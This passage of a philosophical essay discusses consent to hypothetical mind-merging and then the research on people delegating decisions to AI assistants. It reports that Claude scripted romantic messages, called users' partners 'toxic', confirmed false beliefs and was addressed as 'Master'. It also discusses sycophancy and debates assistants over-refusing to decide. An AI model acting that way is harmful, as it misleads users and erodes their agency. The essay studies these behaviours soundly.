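Suppose Leila plays the cello in a string quartet. When the four players slow down together without speaking, they have a good deal of rational unity, at least until the piece ends. They would have some phenomenological unity if Leila could feel the violinist's fingers on the strings. If they had so much of both kinds of unity that they were a single musician with eight hands, they would be a hivemind in the narrow sense.

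### The argument from openness

Danaher and Petersen first argue that we should be willing to consider the idea. Moral norms have changed greatly over time and vary between cultures, so we should accept that ours may be wrong and be open to trying others. A white European man in the late 1700s, for example, would probably have endorsed slavery and legal torture. Western individualism is only one set of norms, and a fairly recent one, and many Buddhists deny that there is a self.

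The philosopher Tim Christie argues that the morality of a Borg-like society would be so unlike ours that we can hardly imagine it. Danaher and Petersen reply that people could form such a society gradually, and have already started by sharing photos and thoughts online. A future implant might let a woman silently tell her husband that she wants to leave a party. A better one might let a grandmother watch a baby's first steps through a parent's eyes.

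This is a good reason to think about hiveminds, but the historical examples also count against giving up individualism. Slavery and torture were wrong largely because of what they did to individual people, and we now reject them partly because we take individuals more seriously. If past moral mistakes should humble us, we should be especially wary of a society in which individuals don't count.

### Four reasons to merge

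Danaher and Petersen then argue that a hivemind would be desirable. They don't claim that it would be better in every way, since any way of life involves sacrifices.

They start with intimacy. People want to be close to each other, but even lovers can't get past the barrier between their minds, and a merger would remove it. One could object that intimacy requires two people. Danaher and Petersen answer that members of a broad hivemind would still be partly separate, and they doubt that intimacy requires separateness anyway. The first answer is good, but the second is hard to accept. If Leila and the violinist became a single mind, that mind would be no more intimate with anyone than Leila is with herself now.

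They argue that humans solve problems by pooling what they know. Some scientific papers now depend on so many specialists that no author understands the whole paper. Greater unity might let people solve harder problems, and it matters more that someone cures cancer than that a particular person does. But this argument supports only as much unity as the problem requires. Researchers can share data and goals without merging into one mind, and a team whose members all think alike may miss its own mistakes.

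Danaher and Petersen also think a hivemind would make people more impartial, because individualism encourages them to favour themselves. In *Merging Minds* (2023), Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues reply that it isn't clear how a collective mind would have this effect, and that it could be partial too. The Borg, for example, favour themselves over everyone they haven't absorbed. Parfit did write that the walls of his "glass tunnel" disappeared when he stopped believing his separate existence was a deep fact, but he changed his outlook without merging with anyone.

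The last argument concerns meaning. On most secular theories, a meaningful life involves feeling satisfied, achieving something valuable, or both, and a collective could do these things as well as a person could. Robert Nozick thought meaning comes from transcending our limits, which a merger would clearly do. Danaher and Petersen add that a collective could live much longer than a human being, as companies outlive their founders, although a company's survival doesn't keep its founder alive.

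The same problem affects much of their case. Leila can enjoy greater intimacy or a longer life only if she still exists after the merger, but in a narrow hivemind she has dissolved. The collective might have a wonderful life, which could be a reason to create it, but it wouldn't be Leila's life. The arguments work better for a broad hivemind, where she would still exist to benefit.

### Individualism, history and slavery

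Danaher and Petersen answer three objections. Some critics think people can't simply stop being individuals. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that each of us has one body and must settle on one plan of action for it. Christie adds that humans are separate organisms, unlike bees in a hive. Danaher and Petersen reply that human culture already resembles a hive in some ways, and that some people, including the philosopher Galen Strawson, report no strong sense of a continuing self. They also say that technology could remove the need for each body to have its own plan, and that a hivemind could be a kind of large individual.

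The point about technology seems right, and Korsgaard and Christie both accept that their arguments depend on how humans currently live. Strawson is less helpful, because someone who doesn't feel he was the same person ten years ago must still decide what to do with his one body today.

Another objection is that communist and nationalist regimes put the group above the individual, with terrible results. Danaher and Petersen reply that these regimes weren't trying to create a group mind, and that nobody should force people to merge. This is fair, but leaders who claimed to speak for the whole people found it easy to ignore anyone who disagreed. Ignoring dissent would be even easier in a collective that speaks with one voice.

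The third objection is that consent may matter only to individualists, so defenders of the hivemind have no reason to insist on it. Danaher and Petersen meet this objection by pointing out that people who haven't merged still live in a world where consent matters, and that others should respect this while those people decide whether to join.

It is harder to show that anyone can validly consent to merge, since joining a hivemind might be like agreeing to become a slave. Danaher and Petersen think the tragedy of slavery is that the slave keeps his sense of being an individual but loses his freedom. If Leila kept enough individuality after joining, she should be free to leave. If she did not keep enough, her choice would be more like euthanasia, and anyone who thinks people can consent to their own deaths should think Leila can consent to this.

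This reply leaves out a possibility between the two. Leila might keep enough of herself to suffer but not enough to leave. Danaher and Petersen can't easily dismiss this, because they insist that merging comes in degrees.

### How far brain-to-brain links have got

Nobody can merge minds yet. According to R&D World, a University of Washington team first demonstrated a link between two human brains in August 2013. In a later study with six people, the team sent signals from one person's brain over the internet to move another person's hand.

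*Multi-Person Brain-To-Brain Interfaces* (Hildt, 2019) describes BrainNet, which linked three people playing a game like Tetris. Two "senders" decided whether to rotate a falling block, and electrodes on their scalps picked up each decision. Magnetic pulses then conveyed it to the brain of a "receiver", who couldn't see the screen and had to choose whether to turn the block. Each sender's message was only a yes or a no. The senders saw the result and could advise a second time. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* still cites this experiment as the proof of concept for linking several people.

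A newer experiment made a richer connection. *Man With Brain Implant Controls Another Person's Hand* (Liarokapis, 2025) reports that a paralysed man used sensors in his brain to move a woman's hand, so that she could do things like pour water. He could also feel what she felt. His signals went to her arm rather than her brain, so she didn't receive any of his thoughts.

In *When Two Become One*, Zohny and Savulescu (2024) also describe systems that turn a person's brain signals into sentences at 62 and 78 words a minute. These systems read from one person's brain but don't put the sentences into another's.

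The closest thing to shared experience is the natural case of Krista and Tatiana Hogan, conjoined twins whose brains connect at the thalamus. Each can report what the other's eyes see and can point to where someone touches the other's body. Krista reacts when Tatiana eats food that Krista dislikes. The twins also say they can talk to each other silently, though Zohny and Savulescu know of no test of this. The twins still have different tastes, which suggests that people could share much of their conscious experience without becoming one person.

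Lyreskog and colleagues classify technologies by how directly they act on the brain and how many directions information flows in. Ordinary messaging apps rank low on both. Experiments so far have linked the brains of a few people directly, mostly in one direction. Other software combines the judgements of many people without a direct link to their brains. The most extreme kind, which they call a "MacroMind", would connect many brains directly in every direction, with an AI organising the results. Strong versions of such links would create a new entity, while weak ones would only help people work together.

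They also discuss three monkeys that jointly moved a marker to earn a treat. Each monkey controlled two of the three directions of movement, and none knew the others existed. According to Scientific American, the monkeys were all connected to one computer, not directly to each other. Most theories of joint action require the participants to intend to act together, which these monkeys didn't. People could similarly contribute to a collective decision without knowing the collective existed, in which case they couldn't have consented to join it.

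Zohny and Savulescu describe degrees of merger between two people. "Connected companions" are an ordinary couple who text and call each other. Their imaginary patient Sarah and her partner go a little further, wearing headbands that detect brain patterns for phrases such as "I love you" and play those phrases in the other's ear. A "harmonized pair" would sometimes share thoughts and feelings directly but remain two people, and a "singular duo" would have one mind between them. Zohny and Savulescu would judge how far a couple has merged by how fast it happened, how long it has lasted, how much control each person keeps, how much their minds depend on each other, and whether they think of themselves as one.

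### Choosing something you can't imagine

Suppose the technology improves and the other three members of the quartet merge completely. They tell Leila that it is wonderful and that she won't understand until she joins.

The philosopher L. A. Paul tells a similar story in *Becoming a Vampire*, from her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). All your friends have become vampires, and they say things like "I'd never go back, even if I could." But you can't know what it is like to be a vampire until you are one. Paul argues that you therefore can't compare that life with your present one, so it is unclear how you could make an informed choice. Your preferences may also change in ways you can't predict. *Should We Use Technology to Merge Minds?* (Danaher and Nyholm, 2021) raises the possibility that fusing minds would be an experience of this kind.

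Paul's solution, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Transformative Experience*, is to choose the experience to find out what it is like, whether or not it is pleasant. That would make sense if Leila were joining for an afternoon. But if a full merger ends her existence, only the collective will know what it is like to be a collective.

Bloom (2019), in *Arguing with the Vampire*, disagrees with Paul mainly about how far data from other people should inform such decisions. His examples include having a child and eating durian, a notoriously smelly fruit. Data could help Leila find out whether merged people stay healthy, treat outsiders well and still play in tune. She could also ask any who had separated again whether they were glad they had.

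The best reply to Paul is that valid consent doesn't require knowing what something will be like. Patients consent to operations they have never had, and a woman can choose to have a first child. Assisted dying is an even clearer case, because nobody knows what it is like to be dead, if it is like anything, yet many people think a competent patient can consent to it. Such a patient knows what her life is like and why she wants to end it.

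So ignorance alone doesn't invalidate Leila's consent. But the dying patient knows that she will die, whereas nobody can tell Leila whether she will survive the merger, cease to exist, or end up trapped inside it. Until someone can, she doesn't know what she is consenting to, even in outline.

### When nobody is left to withdraw

A patient can normally stop a treatment she has agreed to. If Leila merges completely with the group, she may no longer exist to withdraw her consent, so it might seem invalid.

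Assisted dying provides the best answer here too. A patient who has died can't withdraw her consent, but her doctor isn't holding her to it against her will. A slave who can't leave is in a terrible position because he is still there and may want to go, whereas if Leila has really gone, there is nobody left to be trapped. Danaher and Petersen add that a merger might be easier to justify than a death, because parts of the person, including some of her sentience, would continue in the collective.

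That last point could equally count against merging. Nothing more can happen to the patient after she dies, but if some of Leila's sentience continues, things can still go badly for it. Zohny and Savulescu warn that one person might be "locked out" of a merger while the other controls what they say and do.

Research on split-brain patients makes this worry less far-fetched. After surgeons cut the connection between the two halves of the brain, usually only the left half can speak. Researchers once asked each half of a boy's brain separately what he wanted to be. The left half answered draftsman, and the right half answered racing driver. It is controversial whether such patients have two streams of consciousness, but anyone who had only listened to the boy speak would have missed one of the answers. A merged quartet could likewise sound unanimous when it wasn't.

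The comparison with assisted dying also depends on the person's reasons. Many people who support assisted dying are thinking of a patient whose suffering nothing else will end. Leila is healthy and enjoys her life. Someone could therefore consistently help the patient die but refuse to help Leila disappear.

### A contented collective

In Vince Gilligan's television series *Pluribus* (2025), a coded message from space leads to nearly everyone on Earth becoming part of one mind. Jonathan Moreno, in the Hastings Center's *The Benign Zombies of Pluribus*, points out that war, violence and racism have ended and that the members are extremely nice. Of the about a dozen people who remain outside, some fight the change and others don't much mind it.

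The members' apparent contentment doesn't show that joining was good for them, because the collective could report the same contentment whether a bus driver who joined had survived, ceased to exist, or been locked out. If he survived with new preferences, his contentment is some evidence that his life is going well, though he might have hated the idea beforehand. If he ceased to exist, the contentment belongs to the collective and has nothing to do with how he fared. If he is locked out, he may be miserable.

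The collective's approval can't make up for the missing consent either, just as a psychiatric patient's later thanks can't authorise her treatment. Moreno also observes that the collective doesn't care whether individuals survive as long as the whole does, so even an honest report from it might describe the welfare of the whole rather than that of the person who joined.

A defender could reply that big changes often produce the approval people later give them. Parents love their children partly because having children changed them, and we don't ignore what they say about parenthood. The defender is right that we shouldn't dismiss someone's approval just because the change caused it. But some parents regret having children, and some monks leave their orders. Because these experiences don't make everyone approve of them, the approval of those who do is more credible. If nobody who merged could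 ever regret it, Leila could learn very little from their approval.

### Joining by small steps

Danaher and Petersen suggest that people try moderate degrees of merging before doing anything irreversible. Leila could begin by hearing through the other players' ears for an hour at rehearsal. If she liked that, she could share their feelings during a concert, and later some of their memories. She could disconnect at any point.

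This would improve her consent a great deal. At each step she would know from experience most of what she was agreeing to, and people who had tried it and stopped could tell her why. It might also help her survive the merger. Zohny and Savulescu think a gradual merger could preserve the psychological connections that make someone the same person, while a sudden one might be a kind of death.

But every step could also change the person who decides on the next one. By the time Leila considers sharing her memories, a year of sharing the others' feelings may be part of the reason she wants to. Friendships and marriages also change people gradually, but not by acting directly on the brain. In one of Zohny and Savulescu's examples, Sarah's partner secretly stimulates her brain whenever she starts to question the relationship, and she mistakes the result for her own change of heart. Zohny and Savulescu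 suggest that the law could require manufacturers to let users see exactly how the interface is working and to warn them of unauthorised use.

Leila could write a directive telling the others to disconnect her if her deepest values change. The directive becomes a problem if they do change and she likes the new ones. Zohny and Savulescu think advance directives are poorly suited to this situation. Clara's directive was easier to defend because it applied only when she couldn't decide for herself, but Leila may be competent when she tells everyone to ignore hers.

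Regular scheduled breaks would be better. Zohny and Savulescu imagine a singular duo that turns back into two people for a few hours each week, and wonder whose view should count if the separate people refuse an antidepressant that the merged mind wants. Such breaks could also give each person a chance to leave. A few hours may be too short, since at first Leila might notice only what she had lost, as Rita Leggett did without her implant. Leila could instead spend a week at home every two months, talk to someone outside the quartet, and stay separate unless she asked to reconnect.

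The others might want her back, since without her brain they might be unable to recall some of their memories. Zohny and Savulescu say that in such a "divorce" the interests of both sides matter, but that nobody should have to keep sharing their own experiences. The players would therefore be wise to make sure from the start that each of them can still manage alone.

None of these steps could show Leila what a complete merger would be like, because in all of them she can still go home. When deciding whether to take the final step, she would know far more than someone who accepted the visiting collective's offer on the first day, but she still wouldn't know whether she would survive. She would also have little reason to take it, since she could already hear what the others hear and feel what they feel when they play.

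## Users who hand decisions to an AI assistant

Leila's merger is imaginary, but people already hand decisions to AI assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT. They usually do it one question at a time, and nobody asks them to sign anything. A man asks what to text his girlfriend, sends the assistant's suggestion word for word, and comes back an hour later with her answer. His position looks much safer than Ruth's because he can stop whenever he likes, though he may find it harder to stop after a year than after a week.

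### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on this behaviour, an analysis of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are false, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could disempower her by convincing her that the forest is only scrubland, or by pressing her into ranking economic needs above it. If she is short of time and asks it to write to the planners for her, it could also do so by drafting a letter that doesn't reflect her views.

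A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Doctors have this potential too, because they control prescriptions and shape how patients understand their own health, but a good doctor may never disempower anyone. Reality distortion potential is severe when the assistant confirms a delusion or makes things up. Value judgement distortion potential is severe when users systematically hand over their moral judgement, and action distortion potential is severe when they hand over many decisions in different parts of their lives. Ruth would count as a severe case of action distortion potential even if her assistant never made a mistake.

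To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded those that were plainly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. It kept almost 90 percent of the conversations it should have kept. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining conversations on a four-level scale from none to severe and summarised them, and software grouped similar summaries into clusters. Over 95 percent of Opus's ratings were within one level of human ratings. This is a loose standard, since a severe case rated as moderate would still count as agreement.

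Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with about 5 percent for health and under 1 percent for software development, which accounted for some 40 percent of all use.

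The researchers estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. But they say their method can't give precise rates, and that other companies' assistants may behave differently and attract different users.

### Scripts, verdicts and "Master"

In one cluster, users had Claude write their romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. It gave them the exact words and emojis, and told them to wait three or four hours before replying. They sent what it wrote with few changes and came back for the next instruction. In another cluster, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them, and users made relationship-ending decisions on that basis. Some people asked whether to shower or eat first. (The phrases in the summaries are illustrative, not exact quotations.)

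Some users called Claude "Master", described themselves as its servant or possession, and asked its permission for routine decisions. They told it that it knew best and that they were useless without it. These users resemble Ruth more than anyone else in the data, but we can't tell how many of them meant it, because the cluster also includes role-play. Most people who treated Claude as an authority saw it as an expert or mentor. The classifier also picked up conversations in which users had Claude call them "Master".

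The researchers also looked for actual harm, and found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent of conversations. One cluster contained about fifty cases in which people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, mostly to partners, former partners and relatives, and then regretted it. They said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". This is better evidence than an outsider's disapproval, because these people were judging by their own standards. Still, people also regret messages they wrote themselves, and a message may feel less like one's own because it ended a relationship.

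Signs that users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them were more common, at 0.048 percent. Some of these users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most of them continued to hold the false beliefs.

### Why users approved

Sharma and colleagues also studied over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got more approval than average. Approval was well below average when there were signs, often including regret, that a user had acted against their values, but it stayed above average when a user had adopted a false belief.

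This makes sense, because a false belief doesn't feel false to the person who holds it. The ratings therefore only reflect problems that users noticed. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, but one possibility is that different people were leaving ratings.

Companies train their assistants on people's preferences, which might unintentionally teach the assistants to encourage dependence. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score possible answers during training by how likely people are to prefer them. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers and picked the answers that the model scored highest. This barely changed the share of disempowering answers, so the preference model wasn't pushing Claude towards them or doing much to prevent them.

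### What a single conversation can't show

The researchers saw each conversation in isolation. A man who regrets a message the next morning may never tell Claude, so the transcript would make him look better off than he is. Transcripts can also make people look more dependent than they are, as with a woman who asks Claude whether to leave her husband and then spends a month discussing it with her sister. The researchers found no signs that anyone had adopted value judgements that weren't their own, but people could easily do that without noticing.

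The researchers think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, since many people never come back to complain. That is plausible, but classification errors could also make the figures too high. The classifier found signs of regretted or misaligned action in fewer than two conversations in 10,000, so if it wrongly flagged just one in 10,000, more than half of those cases would be mistakes.

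Anthropic's involvement is a reason for caution, although the results aren't flattering to the company. The researchers published their prompts, so other companies can run the same analysis on their own assistants. But outsiders can't check the ratings against the original conversations.

### Deferring without losing anything

Sharma and colleagues say that deference disempowers a person only if it leads her to false beliefs, inauthentic judgements or actions that don't fit her values. On this view, children who defer to their parents aren't disempowered by that alone, and neither are adults who choose relationships in which they give up authority. Sharma and colleagues say something similar about losing skills. A sailor who uses GPS and has forgotten how to steer by the stars can still see the world accurately and go where he wants.

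On this definition, Ruth wouldn't be disempowered as long as her assistant told her the truth and chose what fitted her values. Marina Oshana, who thinks autonomy requires real power over one's life, would say Ruth had lost her autonomy anyway. Sharma and colleagues chose a definition they could apply to a single conversation, and it works well for that, but it doesn't cover domination by the company.

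Garnett distinguishes deferring to someone's judgement from deferring to their will. The man who asks Claude to write a text because it writes better than he does defers to its judgement, and he will presumably stop if the texts go badly. Someone who sincerely obeys Claude as a master defers to what they take to be its will, so bad results may not give them a reason to stop.

### Copying answers and paying to choose

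Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberation. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, where a person uses a tool to support their own reasoning. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* gives using a calculator as an example of offloading.

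In three experiments, 1,372 participants worked through an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles have an obvious answer that is wrong. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult an AI assistant, and the experimenters varied whether its answers were right. The experiments included nearly 10,000 individual trials, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026).

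As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the results, accurate AI advice improved people's scores, while faulty advice made them do worse than people who had no AI. Consulting the AI also made people more confident, even when it led them to a wrong answer.

The lower scores alone don't show that participants were foolish to trust the AI, because faulty advice will hurt even people with good reason to trust it. The scores are more worrying because people can check this kind of puzzle in a few seconds. If the ball costs ten cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the total is $1.20. The added confidence is also a problem, because a person who feels sure has less reason to check.

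Another set of experiments, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), found that people who received AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they would earn more by being accurate. The researchers chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong, so they don't know whether the effect is as large when its advice is usually right. They also don't know whether people trusted the AI or just found it easier to commit to an answer once they had seen one.

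Older research seems to show the opposite attitude to giving up control. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) found that the large majority of their subjects valued the right to decide beyond any benefit it brought them. In their experiment, a person could either choose a task and a level of effort herself or delegate both choices to an agent with different preferences, for whom she could set a minimum effort. People gave up some expected earnings to keep control. Suppose a woman would earn ten francs on average by deciding herself, and won't delegate unless she expects to earn at least eleven. Setting aside any difference in risk, keeping control is worth a franc to her.

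These findings are compatible, because Shaw and Nave's participants never gave up the right to decide. They could reject any of the AI's answers, but many evidently didn't use that right. A person might refuse to sign anything like Ruth's paper, or even pay to avoid it, and still let Claude write all her messages for a year, feeling in charge throughout. The value people put on deciding may therefore keep them from formally surrendering their choices, but it does much less to keep them making those choices themselves.

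### When it is rational to follow an AI

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) asks when people should believe what an AI system tells them. A source is an epistemic authority for someone if it is much better placed than she is to find the truth about some subject and can help her do so. Lange thinks some AI systems, such as well-tested programs that read medical scans, qualify or come close.

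Preemptionism is the view that a person should let an authority's verdict replace her own reasons. Its defenders take Raz's argument for obeying an authority with a better record and apply it to belief. Lange prefers the alternative view that the person should treat the verdict as strong evidence and consider it together with everything else she knows.

Lange thinks the usual objections to preemptionism are more serious when the authority is an AI. Its good record may lead people to assume that it has already considered whatever they know. The AI may also shape what they read, so that they never come across a reason to doubt it, and it doesn't show the hesitation that might warn them about a human expert. If a doctor replaces her own reasoning with the verdict of a program that can't explain it, she is left without any reasons.

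Lange concludes that a person should defer to an AI authority unless one of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have tested the system.
- There is evidence that it is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- She has reasons of her own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

This is closer to preemptionism than it sounds, because she defers if none of the conditions holds. But the last condition matters a lot for a personal assistant. When Martin weighed his own view of fasting against the abbot's, he did worse because his doubts were unrelated to the abbot's mistakes. A user's doubts about an assistant's advice are often a better guide to its mistakes.

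Suppose Dana asks an assistant whether to take a job in another city. She mentions the salary and the rent, but not that her father has started forgetting people's names. The assistant recommends the job, and she feels uneasy. Her unease comes from something the assistant doesn't know, so it is a good guide to where the advice may be wrong. She should tell it about her father and ask again, or use her own judgement.

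Lange's condition about testing also counts against deferring to a chatbot on personal decisions. Researchers can test a program on thousands of scans and find out later which patients had cancer, but nobody has tested a chatbot in that way on whether people should move house or leave their husbands. Lange accepts that few current systems meet the requirements for this kind of authority. Dana can still learn a lot from an assistant about jobs and cities, but she has no good reason to let its recommendation replace her own view.

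### Asking an assistant who is in the wrong

Lange writes about factual beliefs, but many users want moral judgements. In conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged for value judgement distortion, nearly all users asked for a verdict, with questions like "am I wrong?", and few challenged the answer.

The argument for replacing one's own reasons with an authority's depends on the authority's track record. Dana can't establish the assistant's track record on moral questions, because no later test will show who was right, as a biopsy can for a diagnosis. She could compare the assistant's verdicts with her own, but then she would be relying on the moral judgement she proposes to set aside.

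Dana should still consider what others think. If a wise friend says she treated her sister badly, she should take that seriously, especially if she is still angry. Many moral disagreements also depend on facts. If the sisters are arguing about whether their father should go into a care home, an assistant can explain what kind of help people with dementia usually need. It can also ask Dana whether she would object if she were the one giving up work to look after him. She can think about that question without deferring to anyone.

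An assistant has particular weaknesses as a judge of family quarrels. It has only Dana's account, and it may be sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with users or flatter them. Training on human ratings can encourage this. If the assistant would have agreed with whichever sister was typing, its agreement gives Dana almost no new evidence, and she would learn more if it told her she was wrong.

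Dana also needs to be able to explain her decisions. She can reasonably say that she takes a certain tablet because her doctor recommended it, but if her sister asks why Dana has stopped speaking to her, "the assistant said you were toxic" is a bad answer. By Andrea Westlund's standard, Dana isn't answering for her decision if she only repeats a verdict she doesn't understand.

Sharma and colleagues go further. They think each person must discover her own values, so even a well-meaning assistant risks disempowering her if it substitutes its judgement for hers. This is plausible when Dana is deciding how much her career matters to her, since nobody else is better placed to know, but less plausible when she is deciding what she owes her father. She could be sincerely and authentically wrong about that, and someone who changed her mind with a good argument would have helped her.

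### Consenting one answer at a time

Suppose that a year later Dana asks the assistant about nearly everything, including which friends to see and what to say to them. She agreed to each step, but nobody asked her whether she wanted the whole arrangement. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes this process, in which a user gradually stops working out her own reasons and consulting people who might disagree. "Each act of delegation is small," it says, but "the aggregate is a transfer of agency."

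In some ways Dana knows much more than Ruth did when she signed. She reads every message before she sends it and can reject any suggestion. But she doesn't know how often the assistant is wrong, and she may not find out. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez point out in *Autonomy by Design* (2025) that most tools show when they aren't working. A damaged shovel feels wrong in the hand, and a pilot learns what each warning light means. An AI's bad answer often looks just like a good one, so the user can't tell when to stop relying on it and think.

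It also matters where her wish to be told what to do came from. Dana may have always disliked making decisions. But the assistant's developer may also have trained it on ratings from people who liked decisive answers, and a year of such answers may have made her like them more. This could happen without anyone intending it. Her wish might fail John Christman's test of authenticity, because she might well feel alienated from it if she learned that the assistant, in order to keep users happy, had encouraged her to depend on it. We don't know that this happens in practice, and Anthropic's preference model showed no strong tendency in that direction.

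Xu and colleagues conclude that a user's surface consent isn't evidence of autonomy, because someone whose judgement has gradually passed to a machine may be entirely satisfied. This goes too far. Dana's satisfaction is weak evidence, because she might feel satisfied whether or not she was autonomous, but if nothing she said could count as evidence, other people would have to decide for her whether she was free. The paper's more useful suggestion is to look at how she makes decisions. We could ask whether she had real alternatives, whether the reasons were her own, and whether she could disagree. It is a bad sign if she can't remember when she last rejected the assistant's advice.

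Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, describe a related problem they call the "autonomy trap". People exercise their autonomy when they let companies use their data, but they may enable systems that later restrict their choices. For example, someone lets a lender collect her financial history, and an algorithm then classifies her as a bad risk, which makes it harder for her to get credit or housing. She couldn't have fully appreciated this when she agreed.

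Their argument concerns data, but we can extend it to decisions. Each time Dana lets the assistant choose, she exercises her autonomy but may also become a little worse at choosing. Dana's trap is in one respect worse than the borrower's, because she may be losing the judgement she would need to notice that anything was wrong. The borrower has fewer options, but she can still judge them and can see that someone has turned her down.

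The argument that consent is suspect because it limits later choices is persuasive when a person couldn't have foreseen the limits or can't undo them. Limiting later choices isn't enough on its own, since a mortgage and a child both do that.

### Stopping after a year

Dana can close her account tonight, and nobody will force her to come back. On paper, her arrangement is even easier to leave than the carpenter's service, which takes a month's notice to end. Leaving could still be difficult if she no longer trusts herself to manage without the assistant.

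Buijsman and colleagues review evidence that people lose skills when they rely on automated advice. Financial professionals reported that as they used AI more, they knew less about their customers and about how to do their work without it. Doctors became less confident in their own diagnoses. Auditors who had worked mainly with support software were worse at audit tasks than others with similar experience. Students who had reviewed each other's work with AI prompts wrote shorter and more generic comments when researchers removed the prompts, though these students may have failed to acquire the skill rather than lost it.

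These studies concern narrow tasks at work or at university, and some rely on self-reports. They don't show that adults who consult a chatbot for a year get worse at choosing friends or jobs. That is a reasonable fear, because people learn to choose partly by making choices and living with the results. But Dana might also learn from good advice, as people do from a good mentor.

Buijsman and colleagues don't think every such loss matters. A programmer who can no longer write code alone may not mind if the assistant helps him write better programs. They think losing control over one's decisions and values is much more serious. One reason is that the programmer can still judge whether the arrangement suits him. But if Dana gets worse at judging what is good for her, she also gets worse at judging whether to keep using the assistant. Losing confidence can have the same effect even if her judgement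 is as good as ever, because she won't act on a judgement she doesn't trust.

An arrangement that began as delegation can therefore become hard to revoke even when no contract enforces it. It is still far from slavery, and Dana can probably recover her skill with practice. She could write down what she would choose before asking the assistant, and later check how things turned out. After thirty decisions she would have some idea of whether she does better with or without it. She could also spend one week a month deciding everything herself, much as the Dutch patient's doctors could switch off his stimulator to find out what he wanted.

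Spending a week without an AI assistant would be bad advice for some users. Sharma and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the people who relied heavily on Claude had no working support from family, friends or professionals. Someone who says she can't get through the day without an assistant needs help from other people before she is given that advice. The researchers agree that in a crisis a person's safety should come before her empowerment.

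### Should an assistant refuse to decide?

A company worried about dependence could train its assistant to leave important decisions to the user. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how often assistants do this. It tested 25 models on six kinds of behaviour, with 500 simulated requests for each. In the "Defer Important Decisions" test, a high score means that the model left the decision to the user.

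In each request, the simulated user asks the model to make an important life decision and says she will act on its answer. She also argues that the model should decide, for example because she is under stress. The researchers added these arguments after finding that models consistently declined without them. OpenAI's o3 graded the answers by deducting points for specific faults.

The average score was 39.2 percent. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5 percent, Google's 42.5, Meta's 30.3, OpenAI's 26.1 and xAI's 17.8. Scores could vary greatly within a company, and OpenAI's ranged from 48.8 percent for o3 to 2.1 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini. Having o3 grade its own answers is a weakness, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed closely with its grades on the same test. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

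A typical answer expressed hesitation but still recommended a course of action. Many sensible friends would do the same, but Sturgeon and colleagues count it as a partial failure because they assume that people shouldn't rely on current models for consequential decisions after a single brief exchange. They acknowledge that some users may prefer assistants with lower scores, and warn developers against treating the scores as a target. They also asked 468 people to rate some of the answers. Across the six behaviours, o3's ratings agreed with the average human rating better than individual people's ratings agreed with each other. This suggests that o3 applied the criteria competently, but it doesn't show that a high score is good for users.

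Critics can object that refusing to decide is paternalistic. Dana is an adult who has asked a clear question. If the assistant keeps telling her that only she can decide, it treats her as unfit to choose how to make her decisions. A patient who asks her doctor "What would you do?" may feel abandoned if he only repeats the options.

One reply is that an assistant doesn't interfere with anyone by declining to decide. Dana can still ask her sister or toss a coin, just as a man can go on serving his master even if no court will enforce his slavery contract. But she has fewer alternatives if every major assistant follows the same rule. Xu and colleagues add that people who can't get help from a restricted service may turn to models with fewer safeguards, and that a blanket refusal takes help away from users who would have benefited. They also reject automatic restrictions on groups labelled vulnerable,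 because the label becomes an excuse for overriding what a person says she needs.

A better reply is that the assistant may not know enough. A lawyer who won't say whether to sue after hearing two sentences isn't being paternalistic. In the benchmark, the model receives only one message, so it has good reason to be cautious. But an assistant that knows too little has reason to ask questions, and this reply gets weaker as Dana answers them. The assistant starts to sound evasive if it still says it doesn't know enough after she has spent an hour describing both jobs, her father's illness and what she wants from the next ten years.

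At that point the assistant should tell her which job it would choose and why, and what would change its recommendation. She gets the help she asked for, but she still has to accept the job herself. The assistant could also take over small decisions indefinitely, such as what to cook. If she wants it to choose her friends, it should show her every few months what she has handed over and ask whether she wants to continue. Sharma and colleagues suggest such regular check-ins. The assistant should refuse only if she asks for something like the last clause of Ruth's paper and tells it to ignore her objections.

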